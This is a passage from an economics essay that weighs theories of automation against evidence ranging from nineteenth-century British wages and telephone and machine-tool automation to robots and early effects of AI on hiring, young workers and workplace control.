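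New tasks may also have appeared earlier than Acemoglu and Johnson suggest. Crafts notes that the lower middle class, which includes many of the new occupations, grew from 8.6 percent of families in 1798 to 15.4 percent in 1846. He takes this as a sign that new work was already offsetting some of the damage from machines.

### How did each family do?

| | Direction | Timing | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
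| Growth models | The standard version misses the lag in wages; Allen's reproduces it | Allen's version gets the turn around 1840 right | A shortage of capital is plausible, but Allen's version depends on a disputed fall in the labour share |
| Marxian theory | Right about the lag and the loss of control at work; wrong about wages after 1840 | No date | Crowding fits the weavers; it did not hold wages down permanently |
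| Institutional theory | Right that workers without votes or unions would gain little, and that unrest could bring reform | Most reforms came after wages had started to rise | Strong on hours, child labour and the vote; weak on the start of the wage rise |
| Task-based models | Right that machines would hurt some workers and help others | No date | Strong on spinners and weavers; less clear on when new tasks appeared |

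Whether any theory of the labour share did better than a forecast of no change depends on whether Allen's or Crafts's estimates are right. A forecast made in 1800 that the share would stay the same would have missed the 1860 figure by about 4 percentage points on Crafts's estimates and 11 on Allen's.

The pause is a weak test of Marx's theory because he already knew about it when he published the first volume of *Capital* in 1867, more than two decades after wages had begun to rise. The next three decades are a harder test, and they went against his expectation that workers would fall further behind owners over the long run. Real wages grew faster than output per worker and, on Allen's figures, the labour share recovered to its eighteenth-century level. Marx's forecast about large firms was more accurate. Kushnarev (2026), in *Labour Market Concentration Since the British Industrial Revolution*,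 uses records of individual businesses from 1850 onward and finds that market concentration did increase, though at first the labour share rose with it.

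## Which theory fits the age of mass production, computers and robots?

Kushnarev found that in Britain after 1850, firms grew larger while labour's share of income held up. The same pattern appeared in the United States in the twentieth century. The American records are better because the tax authority has published figures on companies by size since 1918. Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann (2024), in *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration*, digitised a century of these figures. The numbers below are the percentage of corporate assets held by the largest 1 percent of corporations.

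| | 1930s | 1950s | 1970s | 1990s | 2010s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All industries | 72 | 74 | 85 | 93 | 97 |
| Manufacturing | 67 | 70 | 85 | 91 | 95 |
| Wholesale and retail | 49 | 44 | 54 | 74 | 86 |
| Services | 46 | 46 | 57 | 80 | 87 |

The largest 1 percent of corporations numbered about 4,600 in 1930 and 58,000 in 2010, so the addition of many tiny companies could have inflated measured concentration. To check, Kwon and colleagues compared the top 1 percent with the top 10 percent and tracked a fixed number of large firms, and concentration still rose. The hundred largest manufacturers held about 20 percent of manufacturing assets in 1909 and more than half by the 1970s.

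Marx's forecast that capital would gather in fewer and larger firms did well for a century, but his forecast about who would own those firms did much worse. The economists Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman estimated in 2016 that the richest 0.1 percent of American households held about 25 percent of all household wealth in 1929, 7 percent in 1978 and 22 percent in 2012. Later researchers put the recent rise lower, but few dispute the earlier fall. Between 1929 and 1978, firms grew larger while depression, war, steep taxes and the spread of home ownership helped make household wealth more equal.

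Marx also expected workers to fall behind, but until the 1970s they did not. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the unions, calculates that between 1948 and 1973 American output per hour rose by 97 percent and ordinary workers' hourly pay by 91 percent. Labour's share of income hardly changed.

Marx's claim that the rate of profit tends to fall is harder to judge. Kwon and colleagues found no long-run trend in profit as a share of sales, although it drifted down from the 1940s to the 1980s and then rose slightly. But Marx meant profit as a share of the capital invested, which could behave differently.

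### Why did workers keep up until the 1970s?

A standard growth model predicts a constant labour share, so it needs no special explanation for these decades. Acemoglu and Restrepo give a more detailed account in their 2019 paper on new tasks. They estimated that between 1947 and 1987 automation reduced the demand for labour by 0.48 percent a year and new tasks raised it by 0.47 percent. Between 1987 and 2017 the loss grew to 0.70 percent a year and the gain shrank to 0.35 percent. They inferred the two effects from falls and rises in labour's share within industries, without counting tasks, so the estimates describe the change more than they explain it.

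Institutional economists point to collective bargaining. Congress protected the right to organise in 1935, and the unionised share of private-sector employees peaked in the early 1950s. In 1950 General Motors and the United Auto Workers signed a five-year contract, often called the Treaty of Detroit, that tied wages to productivity and the cost of living. In return the union largely let the company decide what to build and with which machines. Other large employers copied the agreement.

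Both theories fit, and American averages can't distinguish between them because strong unions and plentiful new work arrived and later declined together. Individual technologies provide better evidence.

### Telephone operators

In 1920 AT&T was the largest employer in the United States, and more than half of its workers were telephone operators, mostly young women who connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. Each new subscriber could call everyone already on the exchange, so the number of possible connections grew much faster than the number of customers. Between 1920 and 1940 the company converted over half of its network to dial telephones, which let callers connect their own calls.

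Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, compared about 2,800 smaller cities, of which 261 switched to dial telephone service by 1940. After the switch, the number of young women working as operators immediately fell by 50 to 80 percent. This eliminated nearly 2 percent of the jobs that young, white, American-born women held in those cities.

They then traced operators from one census to the next, using family-tree records to follow women who changed their names when they married. Ten years after a census, women whose city had switched were 8 percentage points less likely to be operators than they would otherwise have been. Those over 25 were about 7 points less likely to be working at all. Among women who still had jobs, former operators were about 10 points more likely to have moved into a lower-paying occupation.

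The next generation did much better. Young women who reached working age after the switch were just as likely to have a job as young women had been before it, mostly because employers hired more secretaries, typists and restaurant staff. Most of the growth in secretarial work was in industries that had not employed secretaries before, and Feigenbaum and Gross interpret this as new work. The recovery was weaker in manufacturing towns and in places hit hard by the Depression.

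These results favour the task-based models. Automation displaced the existing operators, while new tasks absorbed those who came later. Under Marx's reserve army theory, wages for young women generally should have fallen, but the rather thin wage data show no sign of that. However, the displaced operators mostly did not share in the recovery, and the jobs lost were a small part of the economy.

The switch also comes close to allowing a proper test of Marx's claim about strikes, which would compare similar places with and without unions. Only 13 percent of cities had switched by 1940, and cities whose operators had unionised by 1920 were about 9 percentage points more likely to have done so, even after allowing for size and income. I consider this weak support for Marx, because a city's population explained nearly ten times as much as any other factor, and company-controlled unions had replaced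 most of the independent ones in the early 1920s.

A forecast based only on what the automatic telephone switch could do would have been wrong about the date of its adoption by decades. The switch was invented in 1889, AT&T first installed one in 1919, and the company's last manual exchange closed in 1978. In *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2021) attribute the early delay to the ties between operators' work and billing, pricing and equipment, all of which had to change with it. After that, small exchanges had to wait until the technology got cheaper or their towns grew.

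### Why managers chose numerical control

Machine tools cut metal into parts, and in 1945 a skilled machinist guided each tool by hand. Engineers had two ways to automate this work. With record-playback, which General Electric and a few smaller firms developed in 1946 and 1947, a machinist made the first part while a tape recorded the movements, and the machine then repeated them. With numerical control, a programmer in an office turned the engineering drawing into coded instructions, so the machine no longer relied on the machinist's skill. Industry adopted numerical control and dropped record-playback.

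The historian David Noble's explanation for the choice of numerical control over record-playback fits Marx closely. For *Social Choice in Machine Design*, Noble (1979) interviewed engineers who had worked on both systems. One recalled potential customers asking for a machine that would "do what we say, not what we do". Another told him that record-playback left the machinist in control of speeds and output, whereas numerical control gave that control to management. General Electric began its project soon after a 1946 strike, the largest in its history, which machinists had led.

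Noble gave other reasons why companies chose numerical control over record-playback. Record-playback could not make the most complicated aircraft parts, and numerical control promised larger savings on the templates and fixtures that guide a cut. Above all, the US Air Force spent at least $62 million on numerical control between 1949 and 1959 and bought more than 100 machines for its contractors, so the companies that chose it often did not pay for it themselves.

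British experience suggests that money mattered more than the wish for control. Hamilton (1997) writes that four firms there developed automatic controllers in the mid-1950s, and all four abandoned their early projects because the expected customers never appeared. British engineering workers had strong unions, so if managers mainly wanted power over machinists, they had a strong reason to buy the controllers.

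The design of machine tools depended on who was paying. US Air Force requirements led to machines that were extremely precise but too expensive for most workshops. In the 1960s Japanese toolmakers, with government support, built simpler and cheaper ones for the small firms that were their main customers, and by the early 1970s they led the world market. Noah Smith doubted that governments can steer technology for the benefit of workers. The American and Japanese governments both steered the development of machine tools, but neither did so to benefit workers.

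Management got less control than it had hoped for. The machines made errors that only an experienced machinist could catch, and crashes were expensive, so many companies that had hired unskilled operators soon replaced them with skilled ones. Operators went on slowing the work by turning the speed dial down to 70 or 80 percent. Some managers responded by programming the machines to run at 130 percent.

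Noble also compared two plants with similar products, workforces and machines. At General Electric's plant in Lynn, Massachusetts, only supervisors and programmers could edit the programs, and managers often locked the controls. At a state-owned weapons factory in Kongsberg, Norway, all operators learned programming and edited the programs themselves. The Norwegian metalworkers' union had hired its own computer scientists and won a say over new systems, and it appointed a "data shop steward" to examine them.

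One pair of plants, chosen by a committed critic of management, can't prove much, but it does show that the technology did not determine who controlled it. In *Alternative Forms of Work Organization Under Programmable Automation*, Kelley later found a similar mixture in American plants of various sizes, where office and shop-floor workers often shared control. Kuttner and Fallows argued over Noble's later book on the subject in the *New York Review of Books*. Kuttner, who ran a tool-and-die company, objected that large aerospace firms owned fewer than 10 percent of the machines, and that in small workshops the same person often did the programming and the cutting. Fallows, who had reviewed the book, admired the history but was not persuaded that automation almost inevitably reduces skill.

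Computers made automated machine tools much cheaper from the mid-1970s. In *Computerized Machine Tools and the Transformation of US Manufacturing*, Boustan, Choi and Clingingsmith (2022) compared industries between 1970 and 2010 by how much they relied on tools that were easy to computerise. In the more exposed industries, output per worker rose, while labour's share and the number of production jobs fell. Total local employment did not fall, because other industries hired the people whom metalworking no longer needed. Nearly all of the job losses fell on non-union workers.

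Marx would have expected these workers to organise. Boustan, Choi and Clingingsmith (2024), in *The Political Fallout of Machine Tool Automation in the Mid-20th-Century United States*, found that workers exposed to this automation had less confidence in American institutions and a weaker attachment to the Democratic party, which was closer to the unions. In the South, exposure was associated with more third-party votes and lower turnout.

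### Why did labour's share fall before AI?

Labour's share of income in the American nonfarm business sector fell from about 63 percent in 2000 to about 57 percent in 2016. Within individual industries, the decline began earlier, in 1980, and was largest in manufacturing, retail and wholesale, according to slides from the IEA (2025) lecture to the International Economic Association. The national figure fell less because labour-intensive industries grew as a share of the economy.

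**Automation.** The best-known estimate comes from Acemoglu and Restrepo (2022), in *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in US Wage Inequality*. They divided American workers into 500 groups by education, sex, age, race and birthplace, and estimated how much of each group's work machines had taken over since 1980. The supplement to their paper gives the formula, which for each industry multiplies three numbers and then adds up the results:

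task displacement = share of the group's pay earned in the industry × how far the group specialises in routine jobs there × percentage fall in the industry's labour share

Suppose a group earns 40 percent of its pay in an industry whose labour share fell by a quarter, and is 1.5 times as specialised in routine jobs as the industry's average worker. Its displacement from that industry is 15 percent (0.4 × 1.5 × 25). Groups with more displacement had slower wage growth, and that slower growth accounts for 50 to 70 percent of the change in the American wage structure over four decades.

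This result explains why some groups of workers fell behind others. People often quote it as an explanation for the fall in labour's share too, but the falls in industries' labour shares are an input to the calculation, so it can't explain them. In another version, Acemoglu and Restrepo count only the part of each industry's fall that they can link to automation, which is better evidence that machines were the cause.

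The growth-model explanation for the fall in labour's share of income is that machines became cheaper. Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman found in 2014 that the share had fallen in 42 of the 59 countries they could measure, and they attributed about half of the global fall to cheaper computers and equipment. Their explanation requires an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour above 1. They estimated 1.25, but the reviews that Jones and Tonetti cite put it well below 1. If those reviews are right, cheaper machines should have raised labour's share.

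Anna Stansbury and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 how much extra pay, or rents, workers received from unions, large firms and high-paying industries. In American non-financial corporations, it fell from 12 percent of net output in the early 1980s to 6 percent in the 2010s. If owners kept the difference, it would account for roughly the whole decline in labour's share. Stansbury and Summers added that this loss of worker power would also explain why unemployment could fall so low in the 2010s without setting off inflation.

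The timing is a problem for this explanation. Private-sector union membership fell from about 35 percent in 1953 to about 20 percent in 1980, while labour's share barely moved. Defenders of the explanation can reply that non-union employers kept matching union pay until the political climate changed in the 1980s. That is plausible, but such explanations are easy to find afterwards.

In 2013 the sociologist Tali Kristal combined the two explanations, technology and union decline. Across 43 American industries from 1969 to 2007, she found that labour's share of income had fallen in construction, manufacturing and transport, where unions had been strong, and had risen in finance and some services. In her statistical models, union decline was the main cause of the fall, and computers contributed partly by speeding up that decline. This is the closest any of these studies comes to Marx, because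 technology takes income from workers by weakening their organisation. The mechanism is hard to confirm, since an industry that loses factory jobs to machines loses union members at the same time.

David Autor and four colleagues argued in 2020 that the most productive firms, which they called superstar firms, had captured a larger part of each market. These firms employ relatively few workers for their sales, so labour's share of income can fall even if no firm changes what it pays.

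| | Labour share within the firm | Part of industry output before | Part of industry output after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary firms | 70% | 80% | 50% |
| Superstar firms | 50% | 20% | 50% |
| Whole industry | | 66% labour share | 60% labour share |

Using census data from 1982 to 2012, Autor and his colleagues found that labour's share fell most in the industries that concentrated most, while the typical firm's labour share hardly fell. The second finding is evidence against the view that employers everywhere became tougher. Stansbury and Summers can answer that large firms used to pay much better than small ones and that this advantage shrank.

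A century of data from Kwon and colleagues poses a more serious problem for the superstar theory. In manufacturing, the top firms' share of assets rose by 18 points between the 1930s and the 1970s, when labour's share was steady, and by only 10 points between the 1970s and the 2010s, when labour's share fell. Rising concentration alone therefore can't explain the fall. The theory fits retail and wholesale better, where the rise in concentration and the fall in labour's share both came late.

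Matthew Rognlie showed in 2015 that once depreciation is subtracted, nearly all of the long-run rise in capital's share across large rich economies came from housing. This matters for Marxists because a homeowner's imputed rent is a poor example of industrial capital gaining on labour. Imputed rent can't explain the six-point fall given above, though, because that measure leaves out owner-occupied homes.

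Dongya Koh and two colleagues found in 2020 that the decline in labour's share of American income disappears if statisticians go back to treating software and research as running costs. Suppose workers earn 60 out of an output of 100, and statisticians then reclassify 5 of spending on software as investment. Output becomes 105, all of the extra 5 goes to capital, and labour's share drops to about 57 percent although nobody's pay has changed. But the firm does own the software, so the new accounting partly reflects a real change in capital. Elsby, Hobijn and Şahin had earlier pointed to the movement of labour-intensive production abroad as another cause of the decline.

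Together, these researchers' estimates account for the six-point fall in labour's share several times over, so some of the causes must overlap. Automation can remove well-paid union jobs and help large firms grow, so adding up the studies' percentages makes no sense. I think automation best explains the change in relative wages, while lost bargaining power explains the size of the fall in labour's share well but its timing poorly.

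### Robots in the United States and Germany

Comparing countries helps test the theories, because the same machines went into places with different institutions. Acemoglu and Restrepo's 2020 study of American robots covered 722 local labour markets from 1990 to 2007. To separate the effect of robots from other troubles of American industry, they predicted each area's exposure to robots from its mix of industries and how quickly those industries bought robots in Europe. One more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of adults with a job by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 percent.

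The United States added about one robot per thousand workers in this period. If output had stayed the same, that would have cut labour's share by about half a percentage point, so robots alone explain little of the national decline, though they mattered a great deal in the car-making towns of the Midwest.

Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues used a similar method for Germany from 1994 to 2014. German industry had several times as many robots per worker, and robots again reduced factory jobs, but new service jobs fully offset the loss. Existing factory workers were more likely to stay with their employer, often in new tasks. Young people were hurt instead, because factories had fewer openings for them. In an earlier version of the study, Dauth and his colleagues found that robots raised output per worker but not average wages, and so lowered labour's share in Germany too.

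Boustan and colleagues note that studies of Japan, like those of Germany, find no loss of employment from robots, and that both countries have stronger unions and job protection than the United States. But Germany and Japan also make many of the world's robots and export a lot of what the robots help to produce, which creates work at home. A comparison of these three countries therefore can't isolate the effect of unions.

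Research suggests that worker representation can increase investment without raising wages. Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining studied a 1994 German reform that ended workers' right to a third of supervisory board seats in newly founded stock corporations. Companies founded just before the reform, which kept their worker directors, invested more and outsourced less than those founded just after it. But they did not pay higher wages, and capital received a larger share of their income. Filippo Belloc, Gabriel Burdin and Fabio Landini found in a 2019 survey that European workplaces with elected employee representatives, such as works councils, were more likely to use robots than similar workplaces without such representatives.

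Unions often accept automation and bargain over its terms. Parker (2022), in *Unions and the Political Economy of Automation*, describes how dockworkers stopped the port of Rotterdam for 24 hours in January 2016 to protest its automation plans. After more strikes, they accepted the plans that July in return for job guarantees into 2020.

Institutions clearly changed which workers lost out. In Germany it was young people rather than those already employed, and in American metalworking it was workers without a union. Institutions may also have changed total employment, although trade could explain that. The evidence that they protected labour's share from robots is poor. The best counter-evidence is that labour's share of German national income fell sharply between 2000 and 2007 and then recovered much of the loss by 2019, while the number of robots kept growing. Something other than robots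 was moving it. Tighter labour markets and a new national minimum wage are obvious candidates.

### What would each family have forecast in 1950 and 1980?

Nobody made all of these forecasts at the time, and economists had not yet written down the task-based models in their present form. The table uses the best later version of each theory, so it makes the theories look a little better than it should.

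| | Forecast from 1950 | Result by 1980 | Forecast from 1980 | Result by 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth models | Steady labour share; pay rises with output | Right | The same again | Missed the fall of about six points |
| Marxian theory | Larger firms, a falling labour share, falling profits | Right on firms, wrong on labour's share; profit margins did drift down | The same again | Right on firms and labour's share, wrong on profits |
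| Institutional theory | Unions grow to match big companies, so gains are shared | Right on the gains, wrong on unions | Labour's share falls if unions keep shrinking | Right, but the same condition had failed from 1953 to 1980 |
| Task-based models | Depends on new tasks, which nobody could count | No forecast | Computers replace routine work; labour's share depends on new tasks | Right on routine work, no forecast on the share |

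In 1950, a forecast that labour's share would not change was almost impossible to beat. The same forecast made in 1980 missed by about six percentage points, so predicting any fall of less than twelve points would have been more accurate. A Marxist who predicted such a fall in 1980 would have beaten the no-change forecast, but one who predicted it in 1950 would have waited half a century for most of it. Being right but too early was one of the excuses Tetlock's hedgehogs gave for their failed forecasts.

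In 1980, an institutional economist had the more useful forecast because it depended on union membership, which anyone could measure. Membership had been falling for nearly thirty years and showed little sign of recovering, but nothing in that period suggested that labour's share of income would fall too.

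## What has AI done to jobs, pay and control at work so far?

The record for AI is much shorter than for robots or machine tools. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and agents that can carry out long tasks on their own became common only in 2025 and 2026. Even estimates of how widely firms use AI differ by a factor of more than four.

### How many firms and workers use AI?

Every two weeks the US Census Bureau asks a sample of employers whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. The share that had rose from 17.3 percent in mid-November 2025 to 25.0 percent in the period ending 1 November 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a tracker of the survey by the consultancy Kent Applied. The share stayed between 17 and 20 percent from December to May, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), and growth picked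 up over the summer.

The U.S. Census Bureau has changed its question about AI use twice. Until November 2025 it asked firms about AI "in producing goods or services", and about 10 percent said yes. When it asked about any business function instead, the figure rose to about 18 percent (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). Anyone who joins the two series will wrongly conclude that AI use nearly doubled in a few weeks. Since October 2026 the bureau has asked about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)", because of a presidential order that Willison (2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*) clearly finds absurd. Measured use fell from 24.6 to 24.2 percent with the new wording and then rose again, so the change doesn't seem to have confused many people.

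Other surveys produce much higher numbers. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note by Jeffrey Allen (2026), compares three of them. The table adds a fourth figure from a Census working paper, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026).

| Survey, winter of 2025–26 | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Census business survey | Firms that used AI in any business function | 18% of firms |
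| The same survey, weighted by employment | Workers at those firms | 32% of workers |
| Real-Time Population Survey | People who use generative AI for work | 41% of workers |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Workers at firms whose executives report using AI | 78% of workers |

Part of the gap comes from firm size. About 95 percent of American firms have fewer than 50 employees, but they employ only 27 percent of workers. If 17 percent of these firms and 37 percent of the larger ones use AI, then 18 percent of all firms use it, and those firms employ 32 percent of workers.

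Jeffrey Allen thinks such differences in sampling are the biggest reason the surveys disagree. They can't be the only major reason, because the 32 and 78 percent figures both weight firms by employment yet differ by 46 points. He suggests that people answering the Census survey may think only of substantial uses, while executives may feel pressure to say their firm uses AI. A firm where a few managers use a chatbot to tidy up their emails could easily be a "no" in one survey and a "yes" in the other.

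Most of this use was also light. Only 12 percent of American workers used generative AI every day in November 2025. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. They found that 69 percent of firms used AI, but the executives used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Use varies with education. Barr cites a Federal Reserve survey in which 43 percent of workers with a graduate degree had used AI in the previous month, compared with 10 percent of those with a high school education or less.

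FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product in September 2026. The spending data apparently come from Ramp, a corporate card company whose customers are probably keener on software than the average business.

International comparisons are cruder. *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds* (Ingham, 2026) reports that AI use by British businesses doubled in a year, from 16 to 32 percent, in the government's *AI adoption survey 2026*. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes an Economic Index that counts conversations with Claude instead of firms. For each country, Anthropic divides its share of Claude use by its share of the world's working-age population. The United States had 21.6 percent of all use in September 2025, far more than any other country. On the adjusted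 measure, Australia came first in 2026, with more than six times the use expected from its working-age population, according to *Australia tops Claude usage per capita, Anthropic says* (Tarre, 2026). The index is a poor guide to which economies use AI most, because it covers only one company's customers and Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China.

### Fewer hires and few layoffs

Most firms say AI has not changed how many people they employ. In the Census survey's special questions for winter 2025–26, 95.7 percent reported that AI had not changed their total employment over six months, while 2.3 percent reported an increase and 2.0 percent a decrease. Nine in ten executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues reported no effect on jobs or productivity over three years. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (March 2026), a survey of corporate executives by Salomé Baslandze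 and colleagues, also found little sign of an overall fall in employment. Large companies expected AI to reduce their workforces somewhat, while small ones expected slight growth.

Executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey predicted that AI would cut employment at their firms by 0.7 percent over the next three years. Employees predicted a rise of 0.5 percent.

Questions about headcount can easily miss a change in whom firms hire. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) is based on interviews at 58 American companies that use Claude. According to Neely (2026), in *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan*, two-thirds of the companies were hiring less because of AI, but only two described someone losing a job because AI had eliminated the position. In most cases of reduced hiring, the company planned to handle more business with the staff it already had, and in about a third it left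 jobs empty after people resigned. One company cut the number of document reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90 percent. Faisal (2026), in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet*, reports that contractors, especially those abroad, were affected before employees. Anthropic picked the companies for variety, and they are all its customers, so the two-thirds figure can't be applied to the whole economy.

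A small cut in hiring can have a large effect on young people. Suppose a firm has 100 employees, 20 of them juniors. Each year five juniors move up to replace older colleagues who leave, and the firm hires five new ones. If it hires only two, it will have 17 juniors after a year. Junior employment will have fallen by 15 percent and total employment by 3 percent, without any layoffs.

Juniors make up a smaller share of Anthropic's technical hires than before, according to *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026) reports that the share fell from nearly 30 percent to 9 percent after March 2025. It also relays outside researchers' doubts about Anthropic's motives for publishing the report, since the company may soon sell shares to the public. A company that sells AI has an interest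 in showing that AI replaces work. Anthropic is also an unusual employer, and because it is growing fast, the number of juniors could have risen even as their share of hires fell.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best-known evidence from outside the AI companies is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford. They used monthly records covering millions of workers from ADP, the largest American payroll company, and ranked occupations by exposure to AI. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed occupations fell by 13 percent relative to the least exposed ones after late 2022. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The fall was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks. Pay hardly changed.

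Importantly, they compared workers within the same firm in the same month, which removes the effect of anything that affects all the firm's staff, such as a bad year. What remains is the difference between, say, a software company's young programmers and its young workers in jobs that AI can't do.

In Denmark, by contrast, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that chatbots had no effect on earnings or hours in any of 11 exposed occupations, and they could rule out average effects larger than 1 percent. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), they surveyed 25,000 workers in these occupations in late 2023 and 2024 and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. They then compared how pay and hours changed after chatbots arrived for workers whose employers encouraged the tools and for those whose employers did not.

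That result is less surprising than it sounds, because the expected effect on pay was too small for the study to detect. Users saved about 3 percent of their working time, and Humlum and Vestergaard estimated that only 3 to 7 percent of the productivity gain reached workers' pay, which would raise pay by at most 0.2 percent. The data also end before agents were widely used. Most of the people surveyed already had jobs, so the study could have missed firms that stopped recruiting.

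Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic published the third main study, *Labor Market Impacts of AI*, in March 2026. They measured exposure by the tasks people actually do with Claude, giving more weight to automated use at work, rather than by what a language model could do in theory. Unemployment had not risen noticeably more among highly exposed workers than among others, but workers aged 22 to 25 were about 14 percent less likely to start a job in an exposed occupation than in 2022. The hiring result was barely statistically significant, so it is weak evidence alone, though it agrees with the payroll data. Barr also saw little evidence of displacement across the whole economy and some evidence that young workers find it harder to get started in certain jobs.

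When AT&T automated its telephone exchanges, the existing operators suffered, but the next generation found other work. The effects of AI so far are more like those of robots in Germany, in that existing staff have been fairly safe but young people have had fewer openings. The next generation may again find new kinds of work, but four years is too short to tell.

### AI, interest rates or over-hiring?

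The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates from near zero in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. Technology companies had also hired very fast during the pandemic. Either could explain a shortage of junior office jobs after 2022, so the timing alone can't show that AI was responsible.

Higher interest rates make borrowing and long-term investment more expensive for a whole firm, so Brynjolfsson and his colleagues removed most of this effect by comparing jobs within the same firm. A firm might still cut junior staff first in any downturn, but then young workers in the firm's jobs that were not exposed to AI should have suffered too, and the study found that they did much better. In a later note, the three economists reported that the occupations most exposed to AI had not been the most sensitive to interest rates in the past.

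Over-hiring should weaken hiring only temporarily. A firm that has 10 percent too many people and loses 10 percent of its staff each year to resignation and retirement can remove the surplus in about a year by not replacing anyone. Over-hiring is therefore a good explanation for weak hiring in 2023 but a poor one for weak hiring in 2026, unless firms overshot by far more than 10 percent.

A third test compares firms that adopted AI with firms that did not. Guy Lichtinger and Seyed Hosseini did this in 2025 with data on about 285,000 American firms, identifying adopters by their job advertisements for people to build generative AI into the business. From early 2023, junior employment fell at adopters relative to the other firms, mostly because adopters hired fewer juniors. The weakness is that firms don't adopt AI at random, and the early adopters may have been the same technology firms that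 had hired too many people.

Employment can also stall because the labour force stops growing, even if employers' demand for workers hasn't fallen. In February 2026, Barr noted in *What will artificial intelligence mean for the labor market and the economy?* that job creation and labour force growth had both been near zero over the previous year, and that firms were firing few people.

AI has probably reduced hiring of young people in some exposed occupations, mainly programming and customer service. The evidence that it caused most of the slowdown in hiring since 2022 is weak. The most useful new study would follow individual firms as interest rates fall. If firms that don't use AI start hiring juniors again while similar firms that use it don't, interest rates can't be the explanation.

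### Who controls the time that AI saves?

Marxian and institutional theories both predict that workers will lose control over their work, but employment figures can't show whether they have. Labour process theory, the tradition that Braverman revived, explains the prediction by the fact that an employer buys a worker's time but needs the worker's effort. *Labor, Capital, and Machine* (Qin and Cheon, 2026) restates this argument for people who design software. Because buying time doesn't guarantee effort, managers always have a reason to supervise, and they have several ways of doing it.

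Andrew Friedman distinguished "direct control", which relies on close supervision and leaves workers little discretion, from "responsible autonomy", which gives them leeway so that they will use their initiative for the firm. Richard Edwards described "technical control", where machinery sets the pace, as on an assembly line. Keystroke tracking later brought the same method into offices. Burawoy found machine-shop workers who treated beating their quota as a game and so worked harder than supervision alone could have made them.

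The company interviews contain examples of direct control. Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录* (2026), a Chinese article about the study, reports that some managers used AI-made reports on workloads and error rates to immediately ask staff why they had slowed down. Cawley's *The underlying approach was to shift people’s jobs toward the tasks* (2026) also highlights the study's finding that leaders who push AI can make workers feel watched.

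Workers also resisted. An executive at one company found that employees would not say how much time AI saved them, because they wanted to spend those ten hours a week walking their dogs. They had some reason to keep quiet. Huxiu reports that, among the uses of AI with a clear benefit, 55 percent raised the company's output and 19 percent cut its costs, while only 7 percent benefited employees directly and 1 percent gave them more rest. These are shares of examples from a small set of interviews, but they fit what labour process theory predicts when nobody has bargained over the saved time.

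### Is work getting faster?

In Anthropic's study of its own staff, Wilmers and colleagues report that the company produced more code per person, closed more sales per representative and processed more contracts as agents spread. They followed the same employees over time, so the rise doesn't simply reflect better recruits. Other employers may gain less, because Anthropic has reorganised its work around agents more thoroughly than most companies.

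More code doesn't always mean more finished software, because testing, review and deciding what to build still take human time. Suppose AI lets a team write three times as much code, but the team can check only enough of it to release 50 percent more software. A manager who judged the programmers by how much code they wrote would think they were three times as productive.

AI can also move work from one person to another. Huxiu uses the term "Claude grenades" for cases where a heavy user hands the IT team seven pages of AI-written instructions or has Claude email the whole company. Sending the message takes seconds, but colleagues may need more than ten minutes to work out what the sender wants.

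Managing agents also takes up a growing part of the day at Anthropic, where employees spend about 22 percent of their time on it, more than double the share a year earlier, according to Bot Mutiny. By August 2026, interactive agents there worked six hours for every hour employees worked, and reading everything their agents produced would have taken even non-technical staff half the week. *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that 80 percent of the delays in Claude sessions came from agents waiting for a person, and that the median employee spent 20 percent more time in meetings than a year earlier.

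This is an unusual form of technical control. An assembly line stops the worker from slowing down. Agents will wait, but a queue of them still puts pressure on the person. Anthropic's employees chose how many agents to run, which is closer to responsible autonomy, and they may enjoy the work the way Burawoy's machinists enjoyed beating the quota.

### Has AI reduced skill?

Braverman expected managers to keep the planning and leave workers with simple steps. In some of the jobs that remain, workers instead decide what to do and AI does the work. Hiring managers at Anthropic, for example, now put more weight on judgement and autonomy and less on the ability to carry out technical work.

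The effect on other occupations depends on which tasks AI takes over, as Autor and Thompson's model predicts. In the January 2026 edition of its index, Anthropic compared whole jobs with the same jobs minus the tasks people already do with Claude. On average, the remaining work required less education. Travel agents, for example, would lose complicated planning and keep routine ticket sales. Some other occupations would lose their least skilled tasks. These are only possible effects, because the calculation assumes that people stop doing any task AI helps with, and many don't.

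Claude users are fairly positive about AI's effect on their work, according to a survey of about 9,700 of them that Anthropic (2026) linked to their usage in the index's June edition. Of those who answered, 57 percent said AI had made their skills more valuable and 68 percent said they learned more with it. People who handed over whole tasks were the most optimistic about pay and job security. But about 30 percent of respondents worked in computing, only 12 percent were women, and people who had lost work to AI were unlikely to be in the sample. Anthropic also concedes that people can report learning more while their skills erode.

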